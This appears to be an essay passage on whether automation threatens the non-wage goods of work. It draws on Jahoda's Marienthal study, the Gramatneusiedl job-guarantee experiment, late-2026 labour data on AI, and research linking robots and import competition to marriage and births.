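# Work, Relationships and Meaning in an Automated Future: The Evidence and the Religious and Historical Responses

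## The question, the terms and the state of automation

Automation is the use of machines or software for tasks that employers previously paid people to do. Economists have long studied its effects on wages and employment. A smaller literature in psychology, philosophy, sociology and religious thought examines what people lose besides wages when they lose their jobs. A job determines when a person gets up, whom they see during the day and how they answer a stranger who asks what they do. If machines took over most paid work, a government could replace the wages with cash. Replacing the routine, company and identity that jobs provide looks harder, and people disagree about whether anyone would need to. Most writers use "work" to mean paid employment, which excludes unpaid activities such as raising children, keeping house and running a choir.

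### The worry as an argument

The worry rests on three premises.

1. Paid work supplies people with goods besides pay, and they need those goods to live well.
2. Automation will remove paid work from many people, perhaps from most.
3. Nothing else will supply those goods as well, or to as many people.

Many people will therefore live worse after automation, even if a government replaces all their lost income. A guaranteed income, meaning regular cash payments with no requirement to work, addresses the loss of pay but does not answer the argument.

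Some critics reject premise 1, the claim that work supplies much besides pay. The psychologist David Fryer argued that unemployment hurts people mainly because poverty stops them from planning and acting for themselves. If so, enough money would repair most of the damage. *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (Chan, Bales and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on people without ordinary jobs, concluded that lost income and lost non-financial benefits each explain part of the harm. The anthropologist David Graeber argued that many jobs are tedious or pointless, so the people in them would miss little besides the pay.

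Much of the opposition to premise 2 comes from economists. David Autor and colleagues wrote in 2021 that industrialised countries would have more job openings than workers over the next two decades. In 2022, Laura Tyson and John Zysman also expected enough jobs, given the right policies, but doubted that enough of them would be good. They thereby partly concede the worry, since a bad job may still provide pay but lack many of the other benefits of work.

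Most of the philosophical dispute concerns premise 3. *Is artificial intelligence a threat to meaningful work and living?* (Scripter, 2026) sets out the positions. John Danaher holds that people can find excellence, community, status and a way to contribute in hobbies and voluntary activity, which they now neglect because their jobs take up the time. He adds that jobs are a poor place to look for these goods because they are hierarchical and limit freedom. Max Tegmark lists sports, clubs, congregations and political movements as alternatives. Mark Coeckelbergh points out that if jobs were all that mattered, people ought to welcome smoking and obesity because they create many jobs. Daniel Susskind makes the most general argument, that people find meaning in their jobs because they spend most of their lives there, and would find it in something else if they spent their lives on that instead.

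Tae Wan Kim and Alan Scheller-Wolf reply that an employer gives a person colleagues, equipment and an organisation to act through, and that someone without these can rarely contribute as much. Santiago Mejia replies that Western societies are so organised around paid work that without it people would struggle to say what a meaningful life is. Scripter agrees with Susskind that the tie between work and meaning depends on circumstances, but argues that this counts against Susskind's position, because people live in a society that treats a steady job as proof of respectability. A bookkeeper who loses her job at fifty still lives in that society, with an identity she formed over thirty years of bookkeeping, and the availability of choirs and allotments does not restore what she lost.

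That seems right about her, but not necessarily about her grandchildren, who may never learn to measure themselves by a job. Scripter limits his claim accordingly.

### The transition period and the solved world

Premise 3 therefore needs a stated time period. The transition period is the time when many people have lost their work while others still have theirs. The solved world is an imagined future in which machines do every useful task better than people can. Nick Bostrom has explored it at length, and Danaher has explored a related form.

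During the transition, the norm to work, the shared expectation that able adults should hold a job, still applies, and people without jobs feel the stigma. They can still find other roles to replace a job, such as being a club's treasurer. In a solved world, nobody stands out for being jobless, but software keeps better accounts than a human treasurer, so that role is gone too, and perhaps so is much of teaching, research and care. Danaher's hobbies and voluntary activities are therefore a stronger answer for a bookkeeper who loses her job during the transition than for people in a solved world, although the stigma that hurts her may mean nothing to them.

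The evidence also differs between the transition period and a solved world. Chan and colleagues match groups who already live without ordinary jobs to possible futures. The unemployed are the closest match for uneven displacement, in which some people lose their jobs and their neighbours do not. Lottery winners and retirees are more informative about abundance. Citizens of the Gulf states, many of whom have held comfortable government posts, are relevant to a job guarantee, a public promise of a paid job to anyone who is eligible and wants one. Financially dependent spouses are relevant to a future in which people rely for everything on the state or on a few producers. Chan and colleagues warn that none of these groups is a direct analogue of any future, but they still provide some evidence about the transition. Nobody has lived in a solved world, so any account of one has to rely more on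 philosophers' arguments.

### What a job gives, and what makes a life meaningful

The usual list of the goods in premise 1 comes from the social psychologist Marie Jahoda, who did fieldwork in Marienthal, an Austrian village that lost its factory. She called pay the manifest benefit of a job and named five latent benefits, which come with the job although they are not its official point: daily structure, social contact, shared purpose, status and identity, and regular activity. Other institutions can also provide these benefits, such as a monastery, which provides all five.

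Meaning in life differs from pleasure. Kim and Scheller-Wolf adopt the philosopher Susan Wolf's account, in which meaning arises when "subjective attraction meets objective attractiveness" and the person can do something about or with the object of that attraction. Take a retired bricklayer who loves wading birds and counts them every week for a survey that helps to protect their estuary. He is drawn to the birds, they merit his attention, and his counts do them some good. Cracks in his ceiling would not merit the same devotion. If the birds bored him, the attraction would be missing, and if he became too ill to reach the shore, he could no longer do anything about them. Wolf's account does not require him to enjoy the counting, so it can be meaningful even if he is cold and wet all morning.

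Automation mainly affects whether he can do something. A camera that counts the birds more accurately doesn't change his love of them or their worth, but it is no longer obvious that he does anything for them. Danaher and Sven Nyholm call this kind of loss an achievement gap, in which people lose the credit for a result because a machine did the important part.

Researchers survey people about their moods, satisfaction with life and sense of purpose. The answers can show whether a person feels drawn to something, but not whether it deserves that attraction. Anyone who uses findings about reported purpose to draw conclusions about meaning in Wolf's sense has to judge that separately.

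### Keynes's forecast and the length of the working week

The economist John Maynard Keynes gave the worry its best-known form in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930). Writing during a depression, he predicted that within a hundred years the standard of living in advanced countries would be four to eight times as high, and that people would have ended, or nearly ended, the struggle for subsistence. Along the way they would suffer from "technological unemployment", his term for the job losses that occur when people find ways to save labour faster than they find new uses for it.

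Keynes offered the essay's fifteen-hour week as a remedy as much as a forecast, though readers usually remember it as a forecast of leisure. He thought that for ages to come everybody would need some work to be contented, and he wanted to share what remained as widely as possible. Three hours a day, he thought, would satisfy most people. He dreaded what lay beyond, when mankind would be "deprived of its traditional purpose", and he expected something like a general nervous breakdown. His evidence was the rich of his own day, particularly the wives of well-off men, who no longer had to cook and mend and could find nothing more amusing to do. He thought most people with an independent income and no ties or duties had "failed disastrously" at using their freedom. This is one man's impression of a narrow class, and he wrote that people would do better with a little more experience.

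Friedman (2015), in *Work and Consumption in an Era of Unbalanced Technological Advance*, checked Keynes's forecast against American data. Output per person was on course for the eightfold rise, but the working week was not on course to fall anywhere near fifteen hours. The full-time week fell from 69 hours in 1830 to 47 in 1930 and just under 39 in 1970, then levelled off. It was 38.5 hours in 2012, the same as in 1980. Americans had by then made about a quarter of the cut that Keynes foresaw.

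Friedman attributes the halt mainly to inequality. Real median family income grew by 2.8 per cent a year from 1947 to 1973 but by only 0.3 per cent a year from 1973 to 2012, so most families never received the income that was supposed to let them work less. He also considers whether people stopped cutting their hours because work had become less unpleasant, as office jobs replaced farm labour and domestic service. But that change was well under way long before the 1970s and cannot by itself explain such a sudden halt. If Friedman is right, long hours are weak evidence that Americans value their jobs for more than the pay, because most of them needed the money. Keynes's fear of mass leisure has also never had a general test, because mass leisure did not arrive.

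### Where automation stands in late 2026

AI agents are programs that carry a task through many steps without a person directing each one. As of December 2026, they often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) calculates from data for 2019 to 2025 that the difficulty of the tasks a model can complete with 80 per cent reliability doubles about every seven months. *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Jason Furman, a former chairman of the US president's Council of Economic Advisers, has estimated that about ten people with AI could handle much of the council's analytical work.

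Mass unemployment has not followed. Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, reported that American employers shed 6,000 jobs in November, when analysts had expected a gain of about 90,000, yet the unemployment rate fell to 4.0 per cent. Rainey attributed the fall to people leaving the labour force, which had shrunk by a million in a year. Berger (2026), in *BLS Jobs Report Recap (November)*, doubted that the labour force was really shrinking and noted that the share of people of prime working age with a job had held at 80.7 per cent. CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) linked the weak month to interest rates and inflation.

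Economists call this a "low hire, low fire" market. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* that Goldman Sachs expects this market to last another year and regards the wave of AI layoffs as delayed. Irwin and Brown (2026) suggested in *1m+ missing jobs* that AI may be slowing hiring instead of raising unemployment.

Payroll records give that suggestion some support. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, followed millions of American workers through June 2026 and found no economy-wide displacement. But among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, employment was 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with that of their less exposed peers. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. The shortfall came mostly from reduced hiring and was concentrated in occupations where people use AI mainly to replace human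 tasks. Employment was flat or rising where they use it mainly to assist workers. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors do not claim that the result is causal. The pattern weakens when they control for education, some of the divergence began before generative AI, and national surveys show it less clearly than their payroll sample does. Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, in *Generative AI*, found a similar pattern in France. Since late 2022, permanent hires of young people have fallen more in exposed occupations, while total employment at firms that use AI heavily does not differ significantly from that at other firms.

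Other researchers find little effect of AI on employment. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, used US survey data for June, July and August 2026, when new graduates look for their first jobs. Unemployment among graduates aged 22 to 25 did not spike compared with earlier summers, and it did not rise significantly relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. Including graduates who said they wanted a job but were not searching for one raised the rate by nearly two percentage points, but this broader measure also showed no significant increase in 2026. An October analysis by the Yale Budget Lab, which EconoTimes also describes, found no clear link between AI and employment.

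These results conflict less than they seem to. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors measured employment inside exposed occupations, while Fairlie and Wu measured unemployment among graduates in general. A graduate who cannot find work as a programmer and takes a job in a shop adds to the shortfall in programming employment but does not count as unemployed. On present evidence, premise 2 describes a possible future, with an early sign of it in entry-level hiring. If the change comes first in hiring, young people who never get a first job will fail to acquire the structure and standing that work provides, rather than lose them. The studies of mass layoffs and factory closures, which give some of the best causal evidence on joblessness, follow people who already had jobs. However, Chan and colleagues report research suggesting that unemployment in youth leaves particularly severe psychological scars.

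We can no longer assume that automation will mainly take unsatisfying work. Studies using estimates of automation from 2013 found that the most automatable jobs were also the less satisfying ones, partly because they were repetitive. O'Neill and colleagues repeated the comparison for 417 occupations, scoring each by the average of two survey measures of satisfaction and meaning. They found the same pattern with the 2013 estimates, but it weakened or even reversed with estimates from 2023, which take account of language models and count jobs such as teacher, therapist and senior executive among those exposed to automation. Part of the shift may come from the estimates themselves, since different researchers made the two sets by different methods. A job can also be exposed without being replaced, and a therapist whose software writes up her notes may like her job better.

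The public mostly accepts premise 1. In a US poll that Chan and colleagues cite, 67 per cent of respondents said that people need jobs to have purpose and dignity. Ramamurti explains in *How Americans Feel About a World Without Paid Work* that the polling firm Blue Rose Research had asked 12,000 Americans to imagine a world in which robots and AI do almost all paid work. Younger people and non-voters were the most inclined to welcome the freedom to pursue their own interests, but even among them fewer than 30 per cent did. Respondents also preferred a job guarantee to a basic income. Perrigo (2026), in *People Want Jobs, Not UBI*, found the same preference in a survey of just over 1,000 people from 60 countries, with 52 per cent choosing guaranteed jobs and 39 per cent guaranteed income. Of those surveyed, 40 per cent expected automation to take their own job within ten years, and 21 per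 cent thought that it should.

Such answers are hard to interpret. Gina Neff, a Cambridge researcher whom Perrigo interviewed, thinks that people trust their own ability to get ahead through work more than they trust an AI economy to give them a stable income. If she is right, some of the preference for jobs is a preference for security. The respondents also grew up being expected to work, and they were guessing about a life that few of them had tried.

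## Marienthal, the village that lost its factory and later got guaranteed jobs

Marienthal is an industrial village about twenty miles south-east of Vienna. Hermann Todesko opened a flax mill there in 1830, and the village grew around it as the mill turned to cotton and later to rayon. The company shut the factory one department at a time between July 1929 and February 1930, and demolition began a few days later. By January 1932, 367 of the 478 households had nobody in work.

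Jahoda, Lazarsfeld and Zeisel, in *Marienthal* (1933), studied what losing the factory had done to the village as a community. The three young researchers in Vienna had first planned to study how workers spent their leisure. Otto Bauer, the leading intellectual of the Social Democratic Party, persuaded them to study unemployment instead and suggested the village. They found that the villagers had a great deal of leisure, and called it "a tragic gift".

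### How the team worked

Ten psychologists spent about 120 working days in Marienthal between December 1931 and May 1932. One of them, Lotte Danziger, lived there for six weeks and did roughly a third of the fieldwork, while the three people who wrote the book did little of it. Everyone on the team had to help the villagers as well as observe them. The team handed out about 200 pieces of clothing, taught pattern design and gymnastics, and brought in two doctors who gave free consultations on Saturdays. A researcher who visited a family to ask which child needed a coat could also see how they kept house. The team opened a file on every household, recorded 62 life histories, asked 80 people to write down how they had spent a day, and copied figures from the library, the clubs and the co-operative shop.

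Lazarsfeld wrote in 1971 that the team had never stated its sampling procedures, probably had no good ones, and had developed its categories by intuition. The counts from library and club records are therefore more reliable than the classification of families.

### More time and less activity

Before the closure, people in Marienthal went to the theatre in Vienna, held dances, argued about politics and ran clubs for wrestling, cycling and singing. Afterwards they had far more free time and did less with it. Library loans fell by 49 per cent between 1929 and 1931, although the library had stopped charging for them and had recently taken over a neighbouring village's books. Subscriptions to the *Arbeiterzeitung*, the Social Democrats' daily paper, which was a demanding read, fell by 60 per cent between 1927 and 1930, even though the unemployed could buy it at a reduced rate. A lighter paper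 with the same politics lost only 27 per cent of its subscribers, although it cost the unemployed more than twice as much, so price does not explain why the *Arbeiterzeitung* lost more.

Between 1927 and 1931 the Social Democratic Party also lost 33 per cent of its local members, the athletic club 52 per cent and the glee club 62 per cent, although all of them had cut their fees for the unemployed to almost nothing. Some of the members the glee club lost were office staff who left the village when the plant closed. People kept up memberships that saved them money. The cremation society grew by 19 per cent over the same years, because a small contribution spared a family the cost of a funeral, and the cycling club, which helped members insure the bicycles they needed to look for work, kept its membership steady.

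Near the end of the fieldwork, a researcher noticed that men walked along the main street more slowly than women. The team hid at a window and counted how often people stopped. Of 68 men, 46 stopped at least twice over about 300 metres, compared with 5 of 32 women. Among people who didn't stop, most men walked at about two miles an hour and most women at three. Of 100 men, 88 wore no watch. On their time sheets, men filled whole hours with tasks that take a few minutes, such as waking the children. One 33-year-old wrote "in the meantime midday comes around" for the end of his morning.

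The women's days were full. Three-quarters of them spent the morning on housework, which took longer now that they had to keep patching old clothes. Jahoda and colleagues described them as unpaid rather than unemployed. When the women worked at the mill, they had done their housework late at night after an eight-hour shift, yet nearly all those whose accounts the researchers collected wanted to go back. A woman of 29 said she wanted to return not only for the money, but because she wasn't really alive alone between her own four walls. A woman of 78 said she missed the weaving. Since these women's days still had structure, they must have missed something else about the mill, apparently its company and variety.

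### Four kinds of family

The team sorted families by how they were coping. In the table below, income is in schillings a month per adult man, with women and children counted as fractions of a man.

| Attitude | How the family lived | Share of families | Income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unbroken | Kept house well, made plans, went on looking for work | 23% | 34 |
| Resigned | Kept house well, had no plans or hopes, fairly content | 70% | 30 |
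| In despair | Kept house well, but had given up trying and dwelt on better days | about 2% | 25 |
| Apathetic | Neglected home and children, spent the relief money at once | about 5% | 19 |

The shares are rough. The team knew 100 families in detail, chosen because they most needed help, and estimated the proportions for the whole village from its general acquaintance with the rest. About sixty people had emigrated since 1930, most of them under forty. If they were the more energetic ones, as the researchers supposed, their leaving would have raised the share of resigned people in the village above what unemployment alone had caused.

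Even so, Jahoda and colleagues saw no mass neurosis in Marienthal, whereas Keynes had predicted a general nervous breakdown in a world without work. They thought a close rural community might hold up better than a city. They also didn't find the revolt that many socialists of the time expected from people in such need. The worst panic came straight after the closure. The theatre club put on four productions in 1929 and ten in 1930, though its manager complained that the actors had lost their enthusiasm.

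The children were resigned too. When schools had them write essays about what they wanted for Christmas, the presents the Marienthal children named would have cost 12 schillings on average, compared with 36 in the surrounding villages. Nearly a third of the Marienthal essays were in the subjunctive, with openings such as "If my parents weren't out of work".

### Lost benefits or lost money

The 1933 book contains no theory of work, but Jahoda drew one from it decades later, arguing that the five latent benefits of a job meet lasting human needs. Life in the village could easily have suggested them. The men had lost track of the hours, the women missed company, and the party and the clubs had shrunk. Asked for their occupation at the top of the time sheet, 52 per cent of the men wrote "unemployed" instead of naming their trade. The men spent most of their half-days idle, at the Workmen's Club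 or on a few small chores.

Fryer replied in the 1980s that unemployment harms people mainly through poverty and insecurity, which take away their control over their own future. On Jahoda's theory, by contrast, much of the harm would remain even if people without jobs had a secure and adequate income. Fryer also disputed that the latent benefits come mainly from paid jobs.

Marienthal cannot settle the matter, because its people lost their jobs and most of their money in the same months. Household incomes fell to about a quarter of normal wages. An average day's relief for one man would buy about two kilograms of the cheapest flour, and people ate cats and dogs. The authorities could stop a family's relief if anyone earned anything, and they did this to a man who had made a little money playing the mouth organ. In the table of attitudes, each step down in morale goes with a drop in income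 of four to six schillings a month, which fits Fryer's account well. Some of the causation may run the other way, because a few families had become destitute after the husband took to drink or left. The women wanted to return to the mill for reasons beyond the wage, which fits Jahoda's account better.

Later researchers used surveys to try to separate the two explanations. Creed and Macintyre (2001), in *The relative effects of deprivation of the latent and manifest benefits*, measured both kinds of loss, along with well-being, in 248 unemployed people. Those with more access to the latent benefits had higher well-being, and loss of status appeared to do the most harm. Creed and Macintyre treated the two theories as complementary, which is sensible, since a person can lack both money and purpose. Hoare and Machin (2006), in *Maintaining wellbeing during unemployment*, surveyed 371 unemployed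 Australians and found that the five latent benefits together accounted for 13 per cent of the variation in distress. In their sample, time structure mattered most, rather than status. It is also hard to separate cause from effect in such surveys, because a depressed person may find it harder to organise a day or to feel respected.

Following people as they move in and out of jobs gives better evidence. *Employment affects psychological wellbeing*, a summary from the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine, describes a 2013 British study by Ellen Flint and colleagues, which found that losing a job lowered well-being even after accounting for education, physical health, age and changes in income. Finding a job raised well-being, but by less than losing one lowered it. This counts against the view that the harm comes only from lost pay. It counts less against Fryer's view, because he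 was also concerned with insecurity, and a person's current income is a poor guide to how secure they expect to be next year.

### Health after a factory closes

Adults in Marienthal at first became healthier, because they had escaped the mill's dust and noise, which had damaged their lungs and nerves, and spent more time outdoors. Their children had no similar benefit to offset a worse diet, and the doctors rated a third of those they examined as in poor health. None of the children in poor health had a father in work, compared with 38 per cent of those in good health.

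Modern studies of plant closures provide more evidence about adults. The health effects of ordinary job losses are hard to measure because some people may have lost their jobs through illness, but when a plant closes, the healthy lose their jobs along with the sick. Martin Browning and Eskil Heinesen's *Effect of job loss due to plant closure on mortality and hospitalization* (2012) compared Danish workers who lost their jobs in closures with similar workers who did not. The displaced workers had a higher risk of death, and the difference was largest in the year they lost their jobs.

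Denmark's unemployed had more than flour and horse meat to eat, so closures can evidently harm people who are far from destitute. But they also lost income and security, and the death rates cannot separate the harm this caused from the harm of losing the job itself.

### Guaranteed jobs in the same place

When Austria's authoritarian government put unemployed people into a labour service, Jahoda argued that any work at all would counter resignation, though she opposed almost everything else the regime did. She later became more interested in the kind of work people were given. In exile in Britain, she studied a Quaker self-help scheme for unemployed Welsh miners and wrote about the difference the miners saw between real work and surrogate work. The scheme's leader, who had helped her family escape from Vienna, told her that publishing this would destroy his life's work, and she withheld the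 manuscript for about fifty years.

In October 2020 Lower Austria's public employment service began a job guarantee in Gramatneusiedl, the municipality that now includes Marienthal. The programme offered a paid job to every resident who had been unemployed for nine months or more. Participants first had up to eight weeks of training and counselling. Some then took subsidised jobs with ordinary employers, but most worked for a new social enterprise that did gardening, carpentry, renovation and childcare. All received at least the minimum wage for their occupation. The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Universal Job Guarantee Boosts Wellbeing & Eliminates Long-Term Unemployment* (2023) describes a public garden where anyone may pick vegetables, and a former canteen worker who began an internship in a funeral parlour's office and now also paints its urns.

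In *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal* (2025), Kasy and Lehner evaluated the programme, which they had helped to design as an experiment. They paired the first 62 participants by characteristics such as age, sex, education, health, benefit level and time out of work, then randomly chose one of each pair to start four months before the other. They surveyed both groups in February 2021, when the first group had jobs and the second had just begun training. The table gives the main results. All measures except income run from 0 to 1, and higher scores are better. The last column gives the probability that a gain at least this large would arise by chance if the programme had no effect.

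| Outcome | With jobs | Still waiting | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly income | €1,280 | €888 | under 0.001 |
| Freedom from financial strain | 0.64 | 0.44 | 0.003 |
| Well-being | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.03 |
| Social recognition | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.03 |
| Activity | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.06 |
| Social contact | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.12 |
| Shared purpose | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.16 |
| Time structure | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.17 |
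| Social inclusion | 0.76 | 0.52 | 0.08 |
| Social status | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Physical health | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.12 |

Kasy and Lehner regard these results as experimental confirmation of Jahoda. The results point in the direction she predicted, but the detailed evidence is weaker than their conclusion suggests. Their headline index of the benefits of work rose clearly, from 0.57 to 0.68, but it includes financial strain, which improved more than any of the latent benefits. Among the latent benefits, the improvement was reasonably clear for recognition and slightly less clear for activity. Time structure, shared purpose and contact all rose by amounts that chance could explain. Only about twenty people in each group answered these questions, so the experiment could easily have missed real gains of moderate size.

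Social status did not differ at all between the two groups. A gain appeared only when Kasy and Lehner compared the participants with long-term unemployed people in three similar towns. The average status score in those towns was 0.50 in 2021, while people in Gramatneusiedl who were still waiting for their jobs scored 0.61. Kasy and Lehner interpret this as anticipation. If they are right, a credible promise of a job restores some standing before any work begins. But only about a third of the people they approached in the other towns answered the survey, against nearly three-quarters in Gramatneusiedl, and those who answered may have differed in ways that the researchers could not measure. The gains in status and in the index of benefits persisted in February 2022, but the estimate for social inclusion remained too uncertain to count as a gain.

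Kasy and Lehner expected physical health to stay the same over a few months, so they used it to check whether people were simply giving the interviewers cheerful answers. They found no significant effect. This does not conflict with the Danish deaths, because a survey of about forty people after three months could not detect such an effect.

The experiment compared people who had a job and more money with people who had neither, so like the original study it cannot fully separate Jahoda's explanation from Fryer's. In *Employing the Unemployed of Marienthal*, an earlier version of the paper, Kasy and Lehner (2023) acknowledged that they could not compare participants with people who received the same income without a job. They argued that an extra €390 a month was unlikely to produce such large effects, because most studies of cash payments find small effects on well-being or none. Fryer could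 answer that participants also gained up to three years of security, which a one-off payment does not give.

Kasy and Lehner estimated the effect on the whole town by comparing Gramatneusiedl with a weighted average of similar municipalities, which they had fixed before the programme began. Long-term unemployment fell by about 1.5 percentage points, to less than 1 per cent of the working-age population. Short-term unemployment did not rise, so the guaranteed jobs do not seem to have displaced ordinary ones. Total unemployment was about one percentage point lower than in the comparison average. This last result is less certain, because some towns without a programme had an equal or larger advantage over their own comparison averages.

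The employment service spent €1,785 a month on each long-term unemployed person in Gramatneusiedl, 28 per cent more than the €1,397 it spent in the comparison towns. Participants' incomes rose by almost exactly the extra cost, and the state recovered some of the spending through taxes and social insurance. The Institute for New Economic Thinking had forecast in 2023 that the guarantee would cost slightly less than unemployment benefits, but the later accounts do not support this.

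Benefit claimants had to attend the training, but they could refuse a job without losing their benefits. Nobody refused one, so the results do not come only from an unusually keen minority. A bigger obstacle to applying them to an automated future is that the participants rejoined a town where most adults worked. Some of the recognition they gained may have come from no longer being exceptions. In 1932 most of a jobless man's neighbours were jobless too. Jahoda and colleagues suspected that this had protected people, and that where only some lose their work, they might despair at a higher income than in Marienthal. If this is right, the 2020 programme is the better guide to the transition period, when people are still expected to work. Neither study observed a whole community living comfortably without jobs.

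The employment service had planned to run the programme until March 2024, with a budget of €7.4 million. Of the 112 people who became eligible, 80 found jobs. The social enterprise employed 45 of them and another 22 had subsidised posts, so only 13 held jobs that did not depend on the programme's money. Drawing on the Marienthal experience, the European Commission has offered funding for pilots elsewhere.

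## Marriage, friendship and company where machines take over

Marienthal's clubs lost members after the mill closed, but one village is too small to show whether the loss of industrial work also changes who marries and who divorces. Economists have studied this by comparing hundreds of American labour markets. In their studies, automation affects relationships by changing who works and what the work pays. Machines could also affect relationships without changing anyone's job, if they supply the help and company that people used to get from each other. The evidence on this is newer and comes mostly from chatbot trials.

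### Robots and marriage in American regions

Anelli, Giuntella and Stella (2021), in *Robots, Marriageable Men, Family, and Fertility*, studied people aged 16 to 50 in 741 American commuting zones, the areas within which workers travel each day, from 2005 to 2016. Industrial robots are machines that work without an operator and that firms can reprogram for different tasks, such as welding or packing. Their number in the United States rose from 1.3 to 2.4 per thousand workers over those years.

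The trade federation that collects the figures does not break them down by area, so Anelli and colleagues estimated each area's exposure from the industries it had in 1990. Suppose a fifth of an area's workers made cars in 1990, and American carmakers now have 50 robots for every thousand people they employed then. The car industry adds a fifth of 50, or 10 robots per thousand workers, to the area's exposure, and the other industries add their own shares. The measure therefore reflects national robot adoption in the industries the area had in 1990, so an area can count as exposed even if its own factories never bought a robot.

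Something else might cause both robot use and divorce to rise. Firms also buy more robots when business is good, and good times may prevent some divorces, which would hide part of any harm from robots. Anelli and colleagues therefore used only the part of each area's exposure to robots that they could predict from the spread of robots through the same industries in nine European countries, because family troubles in America are very unlikely to have led European firms to buy robots. They also compared each area with its own past and allowed two years for people to respond.

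Several checks support the view that robots caused these changes. Between 1980 and 1990, before most of the robots arrived, marriage and divorce in the areas later exposed to them were not yet moving in the direction of the later changes. The results also held when the researchers left out the electronics industry, which supplied most of the useful variation, and when they accounted for Chinese imports, people moving house, and state laws on abortion and contraception. Another change that affected the same industries in both the United States and Europe could still explain part of the effect.

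The table shows the estimated effect of 1.9 more robots per thousand workers, which is one standard deviation of exposure. The national increase over the period was 1.1, so an average area would have seen a little over half of each change.

| Outcome | Average | Change with 1.9 more robots per thousand workers | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men's income | $28,320 | −5.8% | Yes |
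| Women's income | $18,250 | −1.6% | No |
| Ratio of men's income to women's | 1.57 | −4.2% | Yes |
| Share of people who are married | 41.2% | −1% | No |
| Share who are divorced | 9.8% | +9% | Yes |
| Share living with an unmarried partner | 3.9% | +10% | Yes |
| Women who had a baby in the past year while married | 3.3% | −12% | Yes |
| Women who had a baby in the past year while unmarried | 1.9% | +15% | Yes |

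The percentages are relative to the averages, so the 9 per cent rise in divorce means that about 10.7 per cent of people were divorced instead of 9.8. The survey had no yearly count of new divorces for the whole period, and the share of people who are divorced can also grow because fewer of them remarry. The overall fall in marriage was small and uncertain, but the effect differed by age. Among people aged 30 to 50, the same increase in robots lowered the married share by a statistically significant 1.3 percentage points, from an average of 58.8 per cent. Among people under 30, the married share rose slightly, if it changed at all. The overall birth rate did not change, and most of the additional births outside marriage were to women who were not living with a partner.

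The share of people with a job in these areas rose by about three percentage points with 1.9 more robots per thousand workers, probably because service firms hired while factories offered fewer well-paid jobs. Women's participation in the labour force grew by 1.8 points and men's stayed the same. An earlier study by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, covering 1993 to 2007, found instead that robots reduced both employment and wages. The marriage results therefore come from families in places where well-paid industrial jobs for men gave way to worse ones, a milder change than mass unemployment.

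### Factories that lost out to imports

In 2019 the economists David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson published *When Work Disappears*, a similar study of competition from foreign manufacturers. In American areas whose factories competed with rising imports, young men's employment and earnings fell relative to young women's between 1990 and 2014. Marriage and births then declined, a larger share of mothers were unmarried, and more children lived in poor single-parent households.

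The two studies' findings agree on marriage and unmarried mothers but differ on births, which fell where imports rose and held steady where robots were adopted. The agreement is stronger evidence because the studies mostly concern different places. Anelli and colleagues point out that the industries that installed many robots were generally not those that moved production abroad, so trade hurt furniture towns while robots hurt food-processing towns. If families changed in similar ways in both groups of towns, the likely cause is the decline in men's industrial earnings, which both groups experienced.

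When a coal boom in the 1970s created well-paid jobs for unskilled men in Appalachia, marriage rates rose. When fracking did the same for men in other parts of the country decades later, people had more children but did not marry more. Anelli and colleagues suggest that social norms had changed in between. Couples in the 1970s who could finally afford a child usually married first, but later couples may not have felt they needed to.

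### Worse prospects for men or more freedom for women

The sociologist William Julius Wilson argued that when blue-collar jobs disappear, men without steady earnings become less desirable as husbands. In his account, men's absolute income matters. The economist Gary Becker focused on the difference between the partners' earnings. In his model, a couple gains from marriage by specialising, with the higher earner doing more paid work and the other running the home. That gain shrinks as women's earnings approach men's. A wife who can support herself can also leave, or ask for more in return for staying.

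Anelli and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate these explanations, because robots lowered men's income both absolutely and relative to women's. Higher pay cannot have freed wives to leave, since women's average income did not rise, although more women had jobs. Among unmarried couples living together, the share of women with a partner more educated than themselves rose by about a fifth. This result fits either explanation, because women may have raised their standards or fewer men may have met the old ones.

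A third possibility is that couples wait to marry until they reach the standard of living of the people around them. Tara Watson and Sara McLanahan found that low-income men were less likely to be married if they lived in a rich city, and attributed half of the marriage gap between high- and low-income men to relative income. If so, automation that lowers everyone's earnings together would harm marriage less than automation that lowers only some men's earnings. Couples would therefore have a harder time during the transition, while the losses are uneven.

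The effects of AI may distinguish between these explanations better than those of robots did, because AI exposes a different group of workers. The International Labour Organization estimated in 2025 that the jobs most exposed to generative AI make up 9.6 per cent of women's employment in high-income countries and 3.5 per cent of men's, largely because women do most clerical work. If an accounts clerk loses her job while her husband keeps his as an electrician, Wilson's account gives no reason to expect more marriages to fail, since the husband is as desirable a partner as before. Becker's account implies that the marriage becomes more valuable to her and harder to leave, so marriage rates would rise and divorce rates would fall. If couples now depend on two salaries, losing hers might instead strain the marriage as much as losing his.

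There is little direct evidence yet on how losing jobs to AI affects marriage and births. Jessamyn Schaller found that births rise when men's job prospects improve and fall when women's do, but that women's prospects have a smaller effect. That suggests a modest rise in births if AI mainly hurts women's job prospects. More marriages would not necessarily mean happier ones. Chan and colleagues report that financially dependent spouses are less able to leave unhappy relationships, so if fewer clerks divorced after losing their jobs, this could be the reason. Experiments with cash payments test more directly whether money makes people freer to leave, because the payments depend on neither a job nor a partner.

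### Deaths of despair

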